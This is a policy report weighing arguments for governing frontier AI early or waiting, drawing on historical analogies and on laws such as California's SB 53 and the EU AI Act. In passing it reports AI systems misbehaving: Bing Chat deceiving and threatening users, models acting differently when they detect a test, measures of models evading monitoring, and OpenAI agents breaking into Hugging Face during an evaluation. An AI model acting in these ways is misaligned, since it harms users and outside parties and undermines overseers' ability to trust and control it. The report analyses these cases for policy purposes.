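By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used the new way of agreeing on keys. A few companies make most browsers and run many of the servers, so they could switch millions of users at once, much as software suppliers corrected date faults for their customers before 2000. The switch has been much slower for signatures and for old equipment in factories, banks and power grids that somebody has to replace by hand.

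The estimated time left to prepare has shortened. In 2019 Google researchers calculated that breaking a common type of encryption key would take a machine with 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 one of them, Craig Gidney, lowered the figure to under a million. The reduction came from better methods of calculation, not from building a bigger machine. In March 2026 Google set itself a 2029 deadline for replacing vulnerable encryption, six years before most governments' final dates.

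If large quantum computers never work, much of this effort will have been unnecessary. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving the American government's civilian systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. That is far less than the country spent on the year 2000 problem, though the estimate excludes private companies and the military. If the computers do work, the public may not learn promptly whether the change came in time, because a government that can read stolen messages has a strong reason to keep that secret.

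## Historical arguments for governing AI early

Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers know which calculations will become easy and which secrets that will expose, but governments preparing for more capable AI know much less about the risks they face. General-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, sometimes gain abilities that their makers did not predict, and experts disagree about which of these abilities will be dangerous.

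The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the report, which recommends no policies.

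The dilemma is a version of Collingridge's, and evidence comes slowly for some reasons particular to AI. Researchers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Companies keep many of their findings private, and few outsiders can repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

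Early rules can also go out of date. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power when answering, so a model can become more capable without crossing the legal threshold.

### Three warnings from history

In September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three academics to advise the state on AI. This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should not rely only on harm that people have already observed. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. They also count simulations,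 attempts to make models misbehave, and historical comparisons as evidence, and they develop three historical comparisons at length.

The first example, the internet, is meant to show how early design choices become locked in. The engineers who built its forerunners for the US Defense Department expected a small community of users who trusted one another. By 1976, computer scientists were warning that most operating systems were very hard to secure.

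In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), apparently to count the machines on the internet. Each copy checked whether a machine already had the worm. Morris worried that administrators would make their machines falsely answer yes, so he had the worm install itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. That was far too often, and the copies piled up until many machines were too slow to use. The worm reached 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day, and Morris could not stop it. He became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and received probation, a fine and community service.

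Bommasani and colleagues argue that officials dealt with such incidents one at a time without fixing the underlying weaknesses. By 2002 the internet belonged to many companies, governments and users, and the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

Email is a better example of lock-in than the worm. The worm used easily guessed passwords and faults in particular programs, and programmers corrected the faults within days. The rules that engineers wrote for email in the early 1980s let senders put any return address on a message. Mail companies have since added checks against forgery, but the checks still have gaps because nobody can make every mail system in the world change at once.

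The cost of the early choices is harder to estimate. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of GDP a year. Better protocols would have prevented only part of online crime, because much of it depends on careless users or on faulty programs written long after the internet's basic design. Stricter security might also have slowed the spread of the internet and delayed its benefits.

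Their second case is the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about the dangers of smoking and paid for research that made those dangers seem uncertain. They conclude that the public can't judge a product's risks if only its makers have the evidence. Secrecy eventually hurt the companies too, since a 1998 settlement with American states required them to pay at least $200 billion over 25 years.

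The energy industry is the third case. In 1968, scientists working for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, reported that carbon dioxide in the air could rise 25 percent by 2000 and might melt ice caps. The industry, including ExxonMobil, later stressed uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues think that independent experts with access to the companies' research could have given governments better grounds to act. For AI, they recommend "trust but verify", in which the state uses companies' expertise but has outsiders check their claims.

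They also describe three successes to show that an industry can do well under regulation. Pesticide regulators reassess products as science advances and allow exemptions in emergencies. California's building code limits the height of a step to 7.5 inches, and builders still put up houses every day. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. As late as 1984, 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear them, but seat belts have since saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful.

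Bommasani and colleagues do not use the cases to accuse AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. They note that many AI companies have published safety plans, but say it is still unknown whether the companies will keep to them.

### When a demand for proof prevents it

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue more generally in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policy should rest on evidence, but that requiring strong evidence before passing any rule can stop people from gathering that evidence.

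One reason to govern AI early is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. The company corrected the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. If lawmakers wait for proof of danger before they require such reports, much of the proof will stay inside the companies.

The law can also discourage companies from looking for dangers in their products. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about describing dangers in writing, because opponents may use what they write in court. In 1981 a California court upheld damages against Ford in a case where its own documents about a dangerous fuel tank had counted against it. A company that investigates thoroughly therefore creates evidence that can be used against it, while a less careful competitor has no such evidence to hand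 over. Requiring every company to investigate and record what it finds would remove the careless company's advantage.

Finally, a good record can be misleading if the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to dismiss engineers' warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on substance, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from rules on process, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a rule on substance, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a rule on process. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to move quickly on a rule that makes companies report what they know.

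They list 15 goals for rules of the second kind. Among other things, governments could require developers to:

- register their most capable models, including those they use only internally
- have independent experts assess the risks and publish their methods
- document how they would shut a model down
- report serious incidents promptly
- leave employees who report violations unpunished.

According to a February 2025 count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States only one, a government institute to study AI risks.

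Critics might object that reporting rules are burdensome and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if lawmakers later go further because of the reports, they would be using evidence as they should.

The second reply is stronger than the first. Registering a model may take an afternoon, but an independent assessment needs scarce specialists and access to trade secrets, and it may delay a release. A rule on process can then have much the same effect as a rule on substance. Reports are also useful only if somebody acts on them, and most donors were slow to act when forecasters warned of famine in Somalia.

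The two groups of researchers are closer on reporting rules than their language suggests. Casper and colleagues were partly criticising a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 others asked for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They complained that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. A year later Bommasani and Li helped lead the California study, which recommends policies to generate evidence and cites Casper's paper in support. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence governments need before they restrict what companies may build or sell.

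### Work that later AI cannot do

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), a group of 25 researchers that included two of the founders of modern AI, made an earlier and shorter appeal to history in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published the following year. They wrote that the world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They also asserted that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. That may be true, but it depends on how likely the danger is, how much the preparations cost and how well they work, and the article estimates none of these.

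If AI advances that quickly, it might also help with the preparations, a possibility Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Someone might conclude that people need only make sure AI does what they intend and can leave every other problem to it.

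MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes sense to wait for AI's help with some problems, such as searching for drugs that AI will soon find much faster than people can. But some dangers could arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use AI to take over a government, and more capable systems would then work for that group.

Other preparations take a long time however clever the advisers are. Countries need years to negotiate treaties, officials need time to learn a subject, and politicians and company heads usually stay in their posts for years. MacAskill and Moorhouse show why time matters by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, later wrote that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had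 been forced to decide within 24 hours.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Two rival countries might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. The average share is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make the deal, and little reason to keep one it had already made unless others could enforce it.

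Much of this argument depends on a forecast of how fast AI will change the world, which no historical case can confirm. If the change takes several decades, governments will have time to learn from mistakes and can leave more for later. Training officials and updating slow procedures would be worthwhile whether the change is fast or slow, so they are safer choices than detailed plans for one imagined future.

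### How well the comparisons hold up

Tobacco is a poor precedent for acting before harm appears, because doctors had already counted deaths from smoking. For the most serious AI dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI, researchers have laboratory tests and forecasts instead of a death toll. The tobacco case also gives little reason to expect disclosure to lead to action. Doll and Hill were independent of the industry, and anyone could read their results.

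The climate comparison has a different weakness, which is that no law as well tested as the physics of carbon dioxide predicts what a larger AI model will be able to do, let alone how people will use it. Bommasani and colleagues also overstate how much the companies' secrecy mattered, since academics had published forecasts as good as ExxonMobil's.

That second weakness makes the case for outside checks stronger for AI than it was for oil. A university could build its own climate model in 1980, but few can afford to build a leading AI model now. AI companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they release, and outsiders can't test the internal systems unless the companies give them access.

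Governments required seat belts and wrote modern building codes only after people had died in car crashes, fires and earthquakes for decades, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the codes took a lot of trial and error. These successes show that companies can prosper under safety rules, but not that officials can write good rules before the harm appears. The ozone treaty and the guidelines on recombinant DNA are closer precedents for governing AI early, because in both cases people acted on a suspected danger and adjusted the rules as they learned more.

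The choice of cases is another problem. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so their three main cases were likely to favour acting early. Some commenters on their draft objected that it left out policies that had failed. A fairer set would include the 1976 swine flu programme, which went ahead after the evidence for it had weakened.

Other commenters thought AI companies were more open than tobacco or oil companies had been, and there is some evidence for this. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

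Advocates of early rules can answer that their argument doesn't require bad motives. An honest company may still lose customers if it delays a product for more tests and its competitors don't, and people outside the company bear much of any harm. Advocates can also answer that weak science is more a reason for reporting rules than a reason against them, because the less people know about a danger, the more they can learn from what companies have already found. Both answers are sound, but they make a much stronger case for gathering evidence than for limiting what companies may build.

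Nuclear weapons are the case in which researchers have most closely examined how much a comparison can establish. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy say that inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software, and that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Hatz replies that a comparison between very different things can still provide concepts such as deterrence, warn against methods that failed before, and make people willing to discuss ambitious proposals.

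Hatz's main example of a warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and some scholars conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. Others attribute the failure to Cold War tension, secrecy or American domestic politics. The lesson for AI depends on which explanation is right, and nobody can test that with a single case. Hatz acknowledges this, and adds that history does not show what would have happened otherwise.

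A greater willingness to consider ambitious proposals also has both benefits and risks. Fear of famine, for example, made people willing to discuss forced sterilisation. Policymakers can therefore use historical comparisons to identify what to try and what to watch for, but not to estimate how likely an early AI rule is to succeed.

### What California enacted

Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, three months after the California study came out, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it made California the first American state with a law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as adopting key elements of the study.

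The law covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

| What the California study favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety and security practices and the results of tests | Requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
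| Companies disclose where their data comes from and how people use their models | Adds no general duty to disclose either |
| Outside experts assess models, with legal protection for independent researchers | Makes large developers say how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any or protect independent researchers |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks |
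| Developers must report harmful incidents, and users may | Requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and lets the public report them too |
| Thresholds do not rest on training computation alone, and officials can update them | Combines computation with revenue, and has a state agency recommend updates each year |

SB 53 almost entirely regulates process. It does not let the state block a model's release. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow that framework. This encourages companies to keep their commitments, but it also encourages them to word those commitments vaguely.

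The law follows the study more closely on trust than on verification. California can punish false statements about safety, but it may have trouble detecting them because the law doesn't require outside assessments. The state will have to rely heavily on whistleblowers and incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports, with companies' names removed, which will give outsiders some idea of how much developers are reporting.

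## Historical arguments for waiting on AI rules, and proposals in between

A year before Newsom signed SB 53, he vetoed a stricter AI bill. Opponents of that bill had their own historical examples, mostly of governments that regulated a technology before they understood it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, made the best-known comparison in October 2023, when he told the *Financial Times* that regulating advanced AI was like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before they existed. According to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us*, he thought it pointless to regulate existential risk when nobody could build a system that learned as well as a cat. He also said AI models could not plan or really reason.

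The history of flight is a reason to put off detailed rules, but not to put off setting up an authority. LeCun was right that nobody in 1925 could have written useful rules for jets. The first jet airliner, Britain's Comet, entered service in 1952. After two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, investigators found the cause by putting a Comet in a tank of water and raising and lowering the cabin pressure until the metal cracked. But in 1926 Congress had already told the US government to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, and Britain had official accident investigators even before then. Those institutions were useful whatever kind of engine came next.

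AI has also advanced much faster than aviation did. In April 2026, two and a half years after LeCun's interview, Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems by itself (*Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute). A system that can do this plans and reasons in any sense that matters to a regulator, so LeCun's description of AI is out of date.

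### The case for waiting

Much of the case for waiting still applies after that change, because regulators still don't know what the next generation of AI will be like. Waiting is most valuable when people are learning quickly, and researchers know far more about AI models than they did in 2023. A law based on today's understanding may be hard to repeal once companies, lawyers and officials have built their work around it.

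Early rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that LeCun warned that such rules would strengthen the biggest companies and accused rivals of claiming that only they could develop AI safely. Meta had its own interest in the matter, since it gave its models away at the time. But fixed compliance costs do favor large companies. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 20 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 billion spends 0.002 percent.

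Others argue that nobody has shown what AI adds to existing dangers. Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who wants governments to keep to existing law until they understand the *marginal risk* of AI, meaning the danger it poses beyond that of ordinary computers. They also quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in 2024 that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly capable AI mean little because there is no past data to check them against.

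The lack of data is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, but it doesn't make the risk small. Someone who thinks the probability is unknowable can't say it is low enough to justify waiting. In the worked example earlier in this report, modest preparation was the safest choice for someone in that position.

The harms of acting too early are also easy to overlook, as they were with food irradiation. If a rule on AI delays a medical discovery, the patients who die in the meantime will never know that the rule affected them. This is a much stronger argument against limits on building or using AI than against reporting rules.

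Advocates of waiting rarely say what would persuade them to stop waiting. The 2024 article by Bommasani, Li and 15 others proposed four milestones, including a list of ways AI could cause harm, research on marginal risk, and a plan for responding to different conditions. Casper and colleagues object that the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. For example, a list of AI risks already existed when the article came out.

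Casper and colleagues also invite readers to guess who wrote three similar passages calling for more evidence. One comes from 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from Fred Singer's 1990 article against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed the California bill. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay but, as the saccharin case shows, it doesn't prove that the letter was wrong.

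### What Newsom vetoed

The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess their risks and be able to shut them down completely. It would also have created a state board to oversee those models, and placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom wrote that California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Supporters of waiting often cite this line, but he also agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

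The veto therefore led to a year's delay and a less strict law. Legislators in other states have made similar choices. CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires a way to shut models down completely. It also finds that the strictest proposals have failed, while those closest to companies' existing practice have become law. That may be because legislators learned what works, or because companies lobbied against whatever cost them most.

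California and New York let developers decide whether to hire outside evaluators, although both legislatures considered requiring it. Illinois has approved a bill that does require it. In a few years, researchers may be able to compare what companies report under the two systems, but large developers operate in every state and may follow the strictest law everywhere.

### Steamboats, meat and the red flag

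In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, Lindsey (2026) compares SB 1047 to older laws that failed or did harm.

| Law | What led to it | What it did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steamboat Act, 1838 | The *Moselle* exploded, killing about 150 people | Made owners obtain a safety inspection | Local judges chose the inspectors, and the law did not define "safe" |
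| Locomotive Act, Britain, 1865 | Heavy steam engines frightened horses and caused fatal accidents | Limited speed to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and made someone walk ahead with a red flag | The same limits applied to the light cars that came later |
| US Steamboat Act, 1852 | At least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay* | Set detailed rules for boilers and licensed pilots and engineers | Local officials still enforced the rules unevenly |
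| US Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | Reports of contaminated food and fraudulent medicines | Required truthful labels | Makers did not have to show that a drug was safe or worked |
| US Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy meat plants | Put federal inspectors in the plants | Taxpayers paid for the inspectors, and the rules favoured the biggest companies |

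The steamboat laws are poor evidence against acting too early. Commercial steamboat service took off with Robert Fulton's *Clermont* in 1807, but Congress didn't pass its first steamboat safety law until 31 years later. It took another 33 years to create a national inspection service, in 1871. That followed the 1865 explosion of the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board. Lindsey cites an estimate of over 1,700 deaths.

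By 1838 it was well known that boilers exploded, yet Congress wrote a law too vague to prevent explosions. Clear evidence of harm shows that people need protection without showing which rule will protect them. Public anger can even leave lawmakers less time to work out which rule to choose. Congress passed the 1852 law 33 days after the *Henry Clay* was lost and almost 11 months before the ship's officers stood trial.

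Lindsey may also judge the early steamboat laws too harshly. He relies on famous wrecks, which can't show whether travel became safer per passenger as traffic grew, and he accepts that the 1852 law helped.

The food and drug laws also responded to known harm. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 drug law did not ban false claims about what a medicine could cure. Makers did not have to show that a new drug was safe until 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans. The meat law better supports LeCun's warning about big companies. The largest meatpackers opposed inspection, then backed it once they saw it would restore customers' trust at public expense.

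The 1865 law and related ones, now called the Red Flag Acts, are the best example of rules that became outdated. Members of Parliament had in mind engines weighing up to 14 tons. German engineers built much lighter petrol cars in the 1880s, but British law treated these like the heavy engines until 1896, when Parliament raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour. The 60 miles from London to Brighton would have taken at least 15 hours under the old limit and just over four under the new one.

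Many people say these laws cost Britain its early lead in making cars. Lindsey repeats the claim but adds in a footnote that he does not try to prove it. The usual figure of a 30-year delay is misleading for petrol cars, which existed for only about the last ten of those years. Before petrol cars, the Acts may have discouraged inventors from building lighter steam carriages, but nobody can measure what they would have built.

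Among other lessons, Lindsey concludes that laws should be specific and that they should adapt to new technology, but these two goals conflict. The 1838 law failed because it was vague, while the Red Flag Act set exact speeds and distances and failed because they did not change. The 1871 law largely avoided both problems by letting a permanent agency write and revise detailed rules. Lindsey faults SB 1047 for leaving technical details to a state agency and board, but his history also supports doing that, provided the officials have the expertise and are independent of the industry.

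### Measuring the wrong thing

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. In 2024 roughly the same models met each test, but computing was getting cheaper. Lindsey cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029.

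At a steady rate, that is a fall of about 27 percent a year, so the cost would drop below $100 million within 18 months. By 2029, $100 million would pay for about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so a model would have to use more than three times the bill's original threshold of operations before the law applied to it. The bill allowed a state agency to change the operations threshold from 2027, but not to lower the cost threshold.

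A bigger problem for SB 1047's threshold was that better training methods let developers build capable models with less computing power. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 3 percent of the threshold to train but outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one test of general ability. An early draft of the bill would have covered any model that performed as well as those above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause after companies objected.

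By the end of 2026, many leading models fell below the threshold. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" may leave out the strongest models, such as Mythos. The disclosure still matters because SB 53, which is already in force, uses the same threshold. A company with large revenues could therefore release a very capable model without having to publish a safety report on it.

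Anthropic's draft federal bill has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and has drawn the opposite complaint. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in October that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he considers the threshold about 100 times too low, since he puts the leading models at around 10²⁷.

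Sacks and Kaplan are describing different parts of the frontier, and no single threshold fits both. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years. Unless the threshold keeps falling, and so covers smaller and smaller companies, it will miss more and more capable models. Combining a low threshold for operations with a high one for revenue would spare start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous.

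Counting operations still has one practical advantage, since a company can estimate the number before training begins, whereas it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The count therefore works best as a first filter for deciding which models officials should examine.

### How Europe rewrote its AI law

The European Union had to make a larger correction. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone.

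A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme, because the same model can screen job applicants, write poems and explain chemistry. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still debating the proposal, and they added separate duties for general-purpose models before adopting the law in 2024. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. CSIS notes that European officials can also designate smaller models, which partly solves the problem SB 1047 had.

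The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

This history supports both sides. The Commission's first proposal misjudged where the technology would go in the next two years, as LeCun would have predicted. But legislators corrected it before the law took effect, and they could do so quickly because they already had a draft law and people who understood it. The postponement is harder to defend as foresight. Employers were already using software to screen applicants in 2021, so the Union was regulating an existing problem in those uses and will have taken more than six years to do it.

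### Promises with a trigger

Some researchers want to decide now what to do later. Holden Karnofsky set out the best-known version in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a specified action if a specified trigger occurs. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must prevent customers from getting that help. If the developer can't, it must delay releasing the model, or even stop developing it.

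The charitable funder Open Philanthropy points out that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment to act if a specified trigger occurs. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away doesn't expect the trigger to occur soon, and so gives up little by agreeing. Making the commitment also lets advocates of waiting answer the complaint that they never say what would change their minds. The planners of the 1976 swine flu programme had set no such trigger.

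A commitment of this kind depends on a test that can detect the trigger, and Open Philanthropy warned that such tests were not on track to do what people expected of them. Suppose a company tests 20 models, two of which have a dangerous ability. If the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of safe ones, it will on average flag 1.6 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones. More than half the alarms will be false, so a manager who wants to release a model will have good reason to doubt any one of them.

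Choosing a trigger is just as difficult. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would rest partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower loss is better.

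Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write programs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives his examples. Three successive versions of Claude had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against o3's 149. The comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data. If they are roughly right, companies that agreed to limit only loss could keep making their models more capable through the second stage, which Kaplan thinks might make them less safe.

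Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models with measures of how well the models can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI they do themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it also promises to let several outside organisations check such figures from inside the company. Those checks would make it harder to misreport whether a trigger had been reached, but they wouldn't make it harder to ignore one.

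### Whether the promises hold

Anthropic made the most prominent if-then commitment in 2023, when it promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

The company gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not followed with rules for all developers, as it had hoped, and it thought no company could achieve some of the strongest protections alone. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It replaced the old promise with regular public reports on risk and published safety goals. It kept a narrower commitment to delay its work if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

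The point about competitors is partly sound. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals and pauses for six, the rivals will reach the same ability after three. One company's pause can therefore delay a danger by at most the length of its lead. Joliot had a similar reason for refusing to keep his uranium research secret in 1939.

But competitors were just as easy to foresee in 2023. A promise to pause is valuable because it binds a company when pausing has become hard, and Anthropic's promise did not last until then. Its critics drew that conclusion, and a public statement in November 2026 cited the change as a reason to call the company unsafe.

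At least one trigger worked. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, and Anthropic did so under its own policy. Its safeguards cost money but allowed it to release the model on time. This is only one company's record, but it fits what happened with CFCs, where companies accepted limits more readily once they had substitutes to sell. Companies are likely to keep promises that let them keep operating, but a promise to stop probably needs a law or an agreement that also stops their competitors.

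### Preparing to absorb the damage

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on controlling AI models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announces a research organisation based on the idea that AI will transform society but that people and institutions will set the pace. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so making models behave as their developers intend is only one of the defences they want. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences.

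The idea resembles Wildavsky's, but Kapoor and his co-authors don't expect resilience to develop by itself. Building it could mean repairing software faster, preparing hospitals and power grids to run without their computers, and watching for new diseases. These measures also protect against ordinary crime, accidents and natural outbreaks, so much of the money would be well spent even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

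They also criticise people who want to protect institutions exactly as they are. If AI finds new drugs quickly but trials still take years, they ask whether regulators can speed up trials without making them less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, meaning that it is a technology that may change a great deal, not a separate species.

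If human institutions do slow AI's effects, governments have more time to prepare than many AI companies believe. Kapoor and colleagues offer some evidence that AI itself still has limits. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve, which could give early warning if AI starts to take over AI research.

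However, slow institutions delay attacks less than they delay useful work. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system, but a thief who uses AI to break into its computers doesn't need anyone's approval. Resilience also takes time to build. Restricting a model like Mythos can give programmers a head start on repairs, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its old software gains little from six months' notice. As Wildavsky accepted, resilience doesn't help with a disaster from which people can't recover.

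### What visible harm has changed

The Trump administration had opposed most AI rules and was trying to block state laws. It first changed course because of what a model could do, before the model had done any serious harm. CSIS reports that after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring companies to submit their most capable models for review before release. The order it issued in June made these reviews voluntary. That month the government also barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model.

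During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawmakers could then cite this incident, instead of relying on forecasts, to argue that AI systems could harm people outside the company that ran them.

California responded in November by suing OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. This gives some support to Casado's view that existing law can deal with AI, because the state did not need a new statute to bring the case. The threat of damages can also make companies careful without anyone having to predict which precautions will work. But courts act after the harm, often years later, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

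In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, introducing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Anthropic's far milder draft would let the government block a model only after convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The gap between the two proposals suggests that the breach did little to settle what the rules should be, much as boiler explosions did not give Congress a method for inspecting boilers.

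It is also hard to say how much of this activity the breach caused. Some of the proposals draw on ideas from before the breach, and AI was becoming more capable and less popular in the same months. By early December, nearly five months after the breach, Congress had passed neither proposal.
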